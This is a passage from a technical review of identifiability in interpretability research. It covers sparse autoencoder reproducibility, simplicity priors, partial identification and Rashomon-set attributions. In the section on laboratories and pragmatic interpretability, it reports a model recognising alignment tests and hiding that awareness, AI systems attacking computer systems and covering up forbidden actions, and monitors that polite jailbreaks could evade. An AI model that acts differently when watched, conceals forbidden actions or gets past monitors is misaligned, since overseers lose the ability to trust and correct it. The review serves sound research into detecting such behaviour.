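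They also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible features to initialize new SAEs. After brief training, these SAEs depended much less on the random seed than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well.

### Designing an SAE to be identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to improve a single run. Under their definition, an SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same strengths for almost every input. For encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, there must be one reordering Π, which may also flip signs, such that

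‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for small ε_z and ε_D. The definition includes the strengths because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee them. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with too many directions in one plane. For example, let four features point along

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The activations (3, 3) equal both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5·d₃ + √5·d₄. Each reconstruction is perfect and uses two features, so two SAEs with this dictionary could represent the same activations with entirely different features.

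To exclude such dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues require that combining features roughly preserves length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This must hold for every z that uses only features active on at least one of two inputs. The example fails because the strengths (3, 3, −√5, −√5) have a squared length of 28 but produce activations of zero. Checking every possible combination of features would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues consider only those that occur in the data.

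They prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable if its dictionary meets this condition, its reconstruction error is low everywhere, and the data contain enough different combinations and strengths of features. While checking the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, they found that one assumption about the variety of feature strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

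Their design makes three changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative strengths, so the dictionary doesn't need separate features for opposite directions. It penalises dictionaries that violate the length condition. It also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. Overlap is the number of features active in both of two runs, divided by the number active in either.

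| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With the length penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full design makes runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, it gives the most accurate reconstruction but less overlap than plain TopK, and most of the gain in stability comes from allowing negative strengths. All three variants beat TopK on another measure, the difference between two runs' strengths. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mostly in training. The reconstruction error on Pythia is also far from zero, so the theorem may not guarantee much agreement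 there.

### Agreement and recovery

Two runs can agree without finding the concepts that the model uses. Nelson and colleagues point out that runs must still agree if they are to recover those concepts, because if two runs give conflicting lists, at least one list is wrong. This applies only to whole lists, so a feature that appears in only one run may still be real, since each run may find a different part of the true list.

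A feature that appears in every run may also be irrelevant to the model. Every SAE might find the disconnected gender neuron that Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagined, because it explains some of the variation in the activations. SAEs can agree because of how researchers trained them, too. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection, and they think this probably explains some of the matches that other researchers found between layers.

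A feature's readability does not establish that the model uses it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones.

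In a control experiment, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, and the readability scores fell nearly to chance. The readable features in random networks therefore seem to come from the text. A random network still responds consistently to each word, so an SAE can find a feature for "percent" even though the network has learned nothing about percentages. Most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The readability scores did not reflect this difference.

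Reproducibility does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score highly. So checking for agreement between runs can catch some features that only look meaningful, but it would not catch the disconnected gender neuron.

Artificial data allow a direct test of recovery, because researchers know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed 3,200 features into 100 activations, making some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another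 type, BatchTopK, recovered three features out of 3,200. TopK is also among the least reproducible types in GPT-2, so a type's recovery on artificial data doesn't reliably predict its reproducibility in a real model, or vice versa.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while severely restricting the directions their features could learn. In one version, each feature had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These constrained SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on standard benchmarks, with 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts. If SAEs can score this well when their features stay close to random starting directions, it is less surprising that different seeds produce different features.

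The constrained SAEs even matched normal ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. Interventions are usually stronger evidence than readability, but an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions, and some may be close enough to a useful direction for an edit to work even if none is a feature the model uses.

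## Can simplicity or usefulness decide between explanations that fit equally well?

An SAE whose features stay close to random directions can still be good for editing facts. Some researchers think an explanation only needs to be useful in this way. Others want to know what the model really does, and they tend to choose the simplest explanation when several pass every test. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes such a tie in published work, where two research groups explained the same model with mechanisms that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

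### Measuring simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to list *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Some of these depend on the data. Accuracy, for example, is the probability that the explanation gives to the observations, and fruitfulness is the same for observations made later. Explanations that fit all the data equally well tie on these virtues, so any choice between them has to rest on other virtues, chiefly simplicity. There are three common measures of it:

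- *Parsimony* is the number of entities in the explanation.
- *Conciseness* is the length of its description in bits, given what the reader already knows.
- *Complexity* is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

Measures of simplicity can disagree. A lookup table with a thousand arbitrary entries might count as one entity and a three-step rule as three, which would make the table more parsimonious even though the rule is more concise. Similarly, a list of the first thousand square numbers is long, but it is simple when measured by program length, because a very short program can print it.

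Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine accuracy and simplicity in one score:

score(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose someone rescues a failing explanation by adding an exception that takes 20 bits to state and makes the data 32 times as probable. With logarithms to base 2, accuracy improves by 5 bits and complexity grows by 20, so the score falls by 15.

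Simplicity is most useful for ruling out explanations that fit only because they are flexible. The alignment map that Sutter and colleagues used to match a network to any algorithm is a kind of lookup table, and its description would be far longer than the algorithm. A score that included the map's length would rule it out. Sparsity, another form of simplicity, recovered the original factors in the rotation example, where the factors were sparse.

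However, the length of an explanation depends on the language we write it in. The hand-built XOR network had two explanations, "at least one input but not both" and "only x₁ or only x₂". The table counts the logical operations in each.

| Explanation | Using "and", "or" and "not" | Using "or" and "but not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one but not both | 4 | 4 |
| Only x₁ or only x₂ | 5 | 3 |

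In the language without "and", we have to write "x₁ and x₂" as "x₁ but not (x₁ but not x₂)", which takes two operations. A single neuron in the network computes "x₁ but not x₂", so this language isn't contrived. By a theorem about program length, two languages can disagree about the length of a description only by a fixed amount, whatever they describe. But for explanations as short as these, that amount can easily exceed the difference in length between them.

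### Two copies of the same signal

Even if everyone agrees on how to measure simplicity or usefulness, several explanations may tie for best. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits that keep some of the components and set the others to 0.

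On ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network perfectly. Requiring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged and turns {A} into {B}, so any preference that ignores the components' names must rank these two circuits equally.

When we intervene on single components, one explanation does fit best. If we set A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} has no working A, so it still predicts an output of X, which is wrong when X is 0. The last column below gives the error over five equally weighted queries (no intervention, A set to 0, A set to 1, B set to 0, and B set to 1), with X equally likely to be 0 or 1.

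| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Error over all five queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 |

The winning circuit is the one that the preference for small circuits had eliminated. Applying that preference before collecting better evidence would have guaranteed wrong answers to some of these queries.

In a trained network, the two copies would rarely be identical, and a small difference in their weights might make one circuit slightly simpler. That would break the tie without giving us any better reason to think the network relies on that copy rather than the other.

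### What a prior adds

Bayesian statisticians express a preference for simplicity as a *prior*, a probability they assign to each explanation before seeing the data. If every extra bit of description halves the prior, an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor. Data that are equally probable under both explanations leave these odds unchanged, no matter how many observations there are. A reader who sees only the final odds might wrongly think the experiments produced them.

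*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity priors as a legitimate way to narrow the class of explanations. Econometricians would call such a prior an identifying assumption. It is reliable if training tends to produce simple mechanisms, and researchers can investigate whether it does. The backup heads in GPT-2 are one reason to doubt that it does, because the simplest circuit that performs the task would leave them out.

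### When usefulness is the goal

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, supports this view with an experiment at Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, which the field had spent years working on, did no better.

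Google DeepMind therefore recommends measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. Its researchers spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. They learned more when they tested their prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found it mostly false.

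A pragmatist doesn't need to choose between explanations that lead to the same decision. In the network with two copies, {A} and {B} predict the output on ordinary inputs equally well, but neither is enough for someone who wants to switch the behaviour off, because removing either component leaves the other one working. Usefulness can therefore settle the choice only after someone has specified the use, and both explanations may be inadequate for it.

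Pragmatists also face identification problems. The rise to 8% could mean that the edit exposed behaviour the model would show outside a test, or that the edit itself caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that a method can do well on a proxy without achieving the goal. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie would do well on a benchmark of such plans but miss strategic deception.

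### A dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described a problem much like parasite features, in which an edit controls a model without revealing how it works. Take a small network of the kind they discuss, with three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the network gets it from h₃. Suppose we run the network on an input of 1, but change only the average of h₁ and h₂ to its value for an input of 5. The average rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so both neurons rise by 2. This makes (h₁, h₂, h₃) equal to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces exactly the output for an input of 5, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is inactive on every ordinary input.

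Makelov and colleagues called this an *interpretability illusion* and reported examples in language models. They also used it to explain why editing a layer can alter a fact even when other tests suggest that the model stores the fact elsewhere.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even good explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. In an invented example, one neuron holds an applicant's income, another holds their spending, and the output is income minus spending. Everyone in the test data spends exactly what they earn. Raising the income neuron by 2 is equivalent to making two changes. The first raises both neurons by 1, which has no effect on the output. The second raises income by 1 and lowers spending by 1, which changes the output but never happens in the data. Editing the income neuron therefore combines an ineffective direction with an inactive one, as the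 illusion does, even though the neuron does hold income and the model uses it.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions in language models resulted from how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated its edits. Better experiments could settle this factual dispute.

The three-neuron edit works for an engineer who only wants to control the output, but a researcher who reports that the network reads x from h₁ and h₂ is wrong. The engineer may eventually need to know where the network reads x too, because someone could delete h₂ as unused without changing the network's ordinary behaviour, and the edit would stop working.

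### Evidence about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers need to match their claims to their evidence if they want those claims to hold in new conditions. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let y record whether the model refuses, and let h be its activations at some layer. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three questions, using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

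- *Association* asks whether the activations predict refusal, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y).
- *Intervention* asks whether forcing the activations to take some value h′ changes the refusal rate, by comparing p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y).
- *Counterfactual* questions concern one event. If the model complied with a particular harmful prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

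| Finding | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| An edit changes the refusal rate | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit works on new jailbreaks |
| An edit would have made the model refuse one prompt | The edit would have worked on that run | The same edit works on other prompts |

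An explanation that succeeds in testing may still fail on new *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Suppose that every harmful prompt in the test set is blunt and every harmless one is polite. A direction in the model's activations that mixes harmfulness with bluntness will predict refusal about as well as harmfulness alone. Pushing the activations along it can also cause refusal, because the push includes some harmfulness. The direction passes both tests, but a monitor that relies on it could miss a harmful request in polite language. Testing polite harmful prompts and blunt harmless ones would reveal the problem.

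Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for precisely specified edits to activations, because anyone with the weights can make the edit and rerun the prompt with the same random seed. Their point applies better to questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. To answer that, a researcher must know which edit adds this representation and changes nothing else.

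Google DeepMind also advises researchers to test their methods on different data, which is how it found the weakness of SAE classifiers. But researchers can't test a method on future models or on jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet. Joshi and colleagues see causal theory as a complement to proxy tasks because it can specify the conditions under which success on those tasks should carry over. Its usefulness depends on whether researchers can check those conditions, which is often difficult, as the theorems about recovering hidden factors showed.

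### Is there one algorithm to find?

Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call the ideal account of a model's internal computation its *ur-explanation* and argue that it is unique. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer.

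This stronger requirement rules out {A} and {B} in the network with two copies, since each sets to 0 a component that is active in the real network. It favours {A, B}, which includes everything. For a large model, though, an explanation that includes everything is too long to use, and different people can shorten it in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and say the best explanation depends on what its user already knows and wants to do.

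Pluralists think that several explanations can be equally legitimate, and physics offers a comparison. Consider a mass m on a spring of stiffness c, with position x, velocity v and momentum p = mv. Lagrangian mechanics starts from the difference between kinetic and potential energy,

L = ½mv² − ½cx²,

and finds the path for which small variations leave the total of L over time unchanged, to a first approximation. Hamiltonian mechanics starts from the sum of the two energies,

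H = p²/2m + ½cx²,

and calculates how position and momentum change from moment to moment. Both lead to the same equation, mass times acceleration = −cx. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, although some philosophers argue that the two theories describe the structure of the world differently.

Two explanations of a network are related in this way if, for example, they differ only by a rotation of coordinates within a block. The circuits {A} and {B} are not, because they imply different results when we set A to 1. Pluralism is therefore a poor defence of an explanation that fails such a test.

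*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines parts of both views. It says that no explanation is correct independently of a purpose, but that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once researchers have specified the interpretability task. It adds that realists, too, need identifiability to claim they have found the true algorithm.

Much of the argument between realists and pragmatists is about how much detail an explanation needs, whether control is enough without understanding, and how soon research should produce results, which are all questions about aims. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that planning for impact steers people away from deep discoveries.

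Other disagreements are about facts, so being clear about one's aims doesn't settle them. One is whether the algorithms in networks are simple enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that they are. Another is whether an edit that works on current prompts will work on future ones.

### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards near-term uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had turned to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

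Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

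For one of the team's newer tools, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

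The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a false sentence reliably stands for a particular activation. Good reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that a description is true, which makes independent checks important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

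Some researchers are more optimistic about the older programme. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a model with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models.

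If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of choosing between SAE dictionaries. They might still have to choose between algorithms, since both explanations of the XOR network are written in terms of whole, readable neurons.

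## What can still be concluded when many explanations fit?

The two explanations of the XOR network give different accounts of its neurons, but both imply that the network answers 1 exactly when its inputs differ. Someone who only needs to know that has no reason to choose between them. Partial identification extends this reasoning into a method for working out which conclusions follow from every explanation that fits, without picking one.

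### The procedure

1. State the claim precisely, as a quantity or as something true or false.
2. Describe the set of explanations that fit the evidence, and list the assumptions that limit this set.
3. Work out the claim for every explanation in the set. For a quantity, it is often enough to find the smallest and largest values.
4. Assert only what holds throughout the set.

In the hand-built XOR network, we can conclude that every perfect circuit contains neurons a, b and p, but not that every one contains q. Similarly, we can conclude little about individual features that vary between SAEs trained with different seeds, but more about the subspace those features span.

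The parts that all the explanations share may not form a good explanation on their own. In the largest Pythia model, for example, the edges common to all five word-frequency conditions recovered little of the circuits' performance. The procedure compares what the explanations imply, and these implications may agree even when the explanations share very few parts.

Reporting only the smallest and largest values in an identified set can also mislead, because the set may consist of separate pieces, as *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) points out. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (2026) studies attributions that researchers see only through several proxies, some of them biased. If at least half of the proxies could be biased, the data may not determine the attribution. For example, if up to two of four proxies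 may be biased and the four give values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, the true value is either 0.2 or 0.6. The single guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 (half the width of the set) in either case, even though the evidence rules out 0.4 as the true value.

### Which linear claims the evidence determines

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two customers whose AI agents book the same hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. The bookings look identical, so they cannot show whether customers would benefit more from soundproofing or from better transport links.

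Linear problems have an exact test for what we can conclude from such records. Suppose the vector b contains the unknown numbers and the evidence consists of equations Ab = q. The evidence determines a weighted sum of the unknowns, dᵀb, for every possible q exactly when d lies in the *row space* of A, meaning that d is a weighted sum of A's rows.

If d is such a sum, with weights v, then dᵀb = vᵀq, which we can calculate from the evidence. If it isn't, some change to b alters dᵀb but leaves Ab the same, so we cannot detect that change from the records. Gupta states the condition for the shares of different customer types in a population, and the same algebra applies to coefficients.

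In the loan records, the two income figures are always equal, so the only equation is b₁ + b₂ = 5. The matrix A therefore has a single row, (1, 1), and a claim passes only if d is a multiple of that row.

| Claim | d | In the row space? | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the weights | (1, 1) | Yes | 5 |
| Weight on the applicant's figure | (1, 0) | No | Undetermined |
| Weight on the employer's figure | (0, 1) | No | Undetermined |
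| Limit when both figures are 1,000 | (1,000, 1,000) | Yes | 5,000 |
| Limit when the figures are 1,000 and 1,100 | (1,000, 1,100) | No | Undetermined |

The records are therefore enough to make exact forecasts for ordinary applicants, but not to determine how the officers weighed the figures. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) warn regulators about this situation, where accurate forecasts make an explanation seem better supported than it is.

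The condition also shows which new evidence would help. One decision about an applicant with figures of 1,000 and 1,100 would determine both weights, because it would add a row that isn't a multiple of (1, 1).

A claim that fails the test can still have a definite value in special cases. For example, if the records had shown a sum of 0 and neither weight could be negative, both weights would have to be 0.

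### Reporting conclusions in layers

Assumptions can narrow the range of answers that the records leave open, but under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make those answers less credible. The law doesn't measure how credible an assumption is, and Manski doubts that credibility has a deep definition. One way to apply the law is to report results under the weakest assumptions first, then add stronger ones in order and show how much each one narrows the range.

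The earlier assumptions about the loan officers can be applied cumulatively to the applicant whose figures are 1,000 and 1,100. This applicant's limit is 1,000b₁ + 1,100b₂ = 5,000 + 100b₂, because the weights sum to 5.

| Assumption added | Weight on the applicant's figure | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule is linear | Any value | Any value |
| Neither weight is negative | 0 to 5 | 5,000 to 5,500 |
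| The applicant's figure counts at least as much as the employer's | 2.5 to 5 | 5,000 to 5,250 |
| Both figures count equally | 2.5 | 5,250 |

Readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. The second row is enough to determine whether this applicant would get a limit of at least 5,000, so there is no need to defend the stronger assumptions below it.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose that 40% of a clinician's patients received a treatment and survived, 30% received it and died, and 30% received something else. If all of them had received the treatment, between 40% and 70% would have survived, depending on what would have happened to the last group. Data from two other clinicians give ranges of 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If we assume that the survival rate under treatment is the same for all three clinicians'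 patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out would not change the result. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption would be false, barring sampling error.

Many researchers dislike this approach because the ranges can be very wide. The statistician William Cochran helped propose such bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but later judged them too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest report of what the data and credible assumptions can establish, and that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still accept it. He also criticises researchers who avoid wide ranges by switching to a different question that they can answer exactly with the data. The analyst in the lending example did this by dropping an awkward query to get a unique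 explanation.

### Keeping what every good model supports

*Partial Order in Chaos* applies the procedure to attributions. It keeps a statement, such as "age matters more than income for this prediction", only if the statement holds for every model in the Rashomon set. The result is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of input variables and leaves others unranked.

In one test, five neural networks learned from simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ played identical roles. In four of the networks, and on average, x₂ received more credit than x₁. In the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, x₁ received more. Because the order differs between networks, the method does not rank x₁ against x₂, which is correct here, but it does rank both above x₃.

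The same method compared the COMPAS scores of two defendants, using kernel models trained to imitate the scores. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. In the best model, race explained part of the difference. In some models with a loss up to 2% higher, the contribution of race had the opposite sign, so the method supports no conclusion about race. In all the models, age raised the younger man's score and was the most important factor.

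*Partial Order in Chaos* drops a statement that 999 models support if one model contradicts it, because that model has met the same standard of accuracy as the rest. Majority rule can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one model ranks three variables A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three models put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority order is circular.

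Even if all the models of COMPAS agree, they might be wrong about the real system, because they used seven variables and it considers 137 factors. Checking for agreement on one variable at a time also misses claims about several variables together, such as the earlier one that a good model could ignore either of two correlated inputs but not both.

Models can also agree because they are too alike. For a dataset on incomes, *Partial Order in Chaos* considered every forest built from at least 798 of the same 1,000 decision trees. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they are much more likely to agree. Gender received little credit for one woman's prediction in any of them, and the paper suggests that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models rely on gender. That argument goes too far, because the forests are only part of the Rashomon set and other variables,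 such as marital status, may carry information about gender.

Other methods do not require unanimous agreement. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses language models to generate many explanations of a dataset, splits them into short claims, and keeps the majority view. The majority view becomes more stable as the number of explanations grows, but this shows only that repeating the same search would give the same result, which could reflect a tendency of the language model. Another option is to average rankings, but *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) observes that much of an averaged ranking lacks unanimous support, and questions whether a reported list of important genes appears in any single fitted model.

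A researcher can also report how much the models' explanations differ. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a score for *explanation hackability*, the freedom to choose, from many good models, one whose explanation supports the desired conclusion. A score of 0.6 means that even the variable that most often ranks among the most important does so in only 40% of the good models.

### Editing models until they agree

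*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proposes something more ambitious, which is to remove the disagreement. Two models with conflicting predictions cannot both be right. Suppose model A gives everyone in a large group a 70% risk of reoffending, model B gives them 30%, and 40% of the group go on to reoffend. Lowering A's predictions for this group from 70% to 40% makes them correct on average and reduces A's mean squared error there by 0.3², or 0.09. The analyst then looks for another group on which the models disagree.

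If two models' predictions for a group differ by at least g, one model must be wrong by at least g/2 on average, so each correction reduces the squared error in that group by at least g²/4. The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and by then the models agree about almost everyone. The corrected models may no longer belong to the original class, as when a linear model acquires exceptions for particular groups. Roth and colleagues argue that equally accurate models can disagree substantially only because analysts restrict the class.

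In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) tried a version of this on 25 good models for each of four datasets. When they edited pairs of models, the share of predictions that differed by more than 0.05 fell by between 90.5% and 99.8%, and accuracy changed little.

Agreement between models doesn't make their predictions true. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No one could use weather records to tell which world they were in, although the true probability of rain tomorrow is 50% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second. The models may also disagree about a few people, and Roth and colleagues suggest referring those cases to experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

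Reconciliation also cannot detect errors that all the models share. Haghighat and colleagues therefore added a step that compares each model's predictions with the actual outcomes of similar cases. Another step reverses outcomes in the training data when the average model confidently contradicts them. This may fix recording errors, but if the models share a mistake, it deletes the evidence of it.

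Reconciliation's main limitation for explanations is that it responds only to conflicting predictions. The two trained lending models make the same predictions for everyone on file, so there is nothing to reconcile, and their different explanations remain. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension that also makes models agree on the best action for each person. That would help a bank treat applicants consistently, but the bank still wouldn't know which weights are right.

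### The rival that the search missed

All these methods depend on having the right set of models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) distinguishes between enumerating the set, sampling from it, and searching it for a model with a particular property. Sampling is the usual choice for neural networks, but it can miss an important competing model.

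Faster sampling doesn't necessarily solve this. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) generates good models by randomly perturbing the weights of one trained network, which is 20 to 5,000 times faster than training new ones. But models derived from a single network may resemble it closely.

Suppose that 1% of the good models contradict a claim, and an analyst draws 25 at random. The probability that none of the 25 contradicts it is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The analyst would need about 300 models to have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample, and even this assumes that every good model is equally likely to be drawn.

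A claim can be false even when every sampled explanation agrees with it, but one counterexample is enough to withdraw it. It therefore makes sense to search directly for an explanation that contradicts the claim. Chen and colleagues did this for circuits by penalising overlap with the first circuit. For linear models with squared error, such a search can prove that no contradicting explanation exists, because there are exact formulas for the largest and smallest values of the quantity in the claim. For neural networks, a failed search does not rule out a contradicting explanation.

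### Choosing before the question is settled

Regulators and companies often have to act while several explanations still fit. Mukundan and colleagues propose asking first whether an action is justified across the whole range of possibilities. For example, 1,000 recorded cases of a disease could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. A plan that makes sense for both numbers can go ahead.

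Choosing an action is harder when the best one depends on which explanation is true. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Manski objects that they usually assume a scientist must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. A decision-maker can instead compare how each action would turn out under every remaining hypothesis.

Suppose two explanations of an AI system fit all the recorded evidence. One implies that the system will do harm in use, and the other implies that it won't. Approving the system causes a loss of 100 if the harmful explanation is true, and withholding it forfeits benefits worth 20 if the harmless one is true. Let p be the probability that the harmful explanation is true. The *regret* of an action is how much worse its outcome is than the outcome of the best action under the same explanation.

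| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost | Worst cost | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 100 | 0 | 100p | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 20 | 20(1 − p) | 20 | 20 |
| Approve with probability 1/6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Three common rules each minimise one of the last three columns. The Bayesian rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which means approving if p is below 1/6 and withholding if it is above. *Maximin* is to choose the action whose worst case is least bad, and *minimax regret* is to choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. If the only options are to approve or withhold, the last two rules both lead to withholding, and neither requires a value for p.

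Maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice here because, under each explanation, the best action causes no loss. They can also conflict. Suppose a similar system is already in use elsewhere, so withholding this one would still leave a loss of 90 if the harmful explanation is true. Maximin would still lead us to withhold, because 90 is less than 100. But approving would add only 10 to the harm, while withholding could lose benefits worth 20, so minimax regret would lead us to approve.

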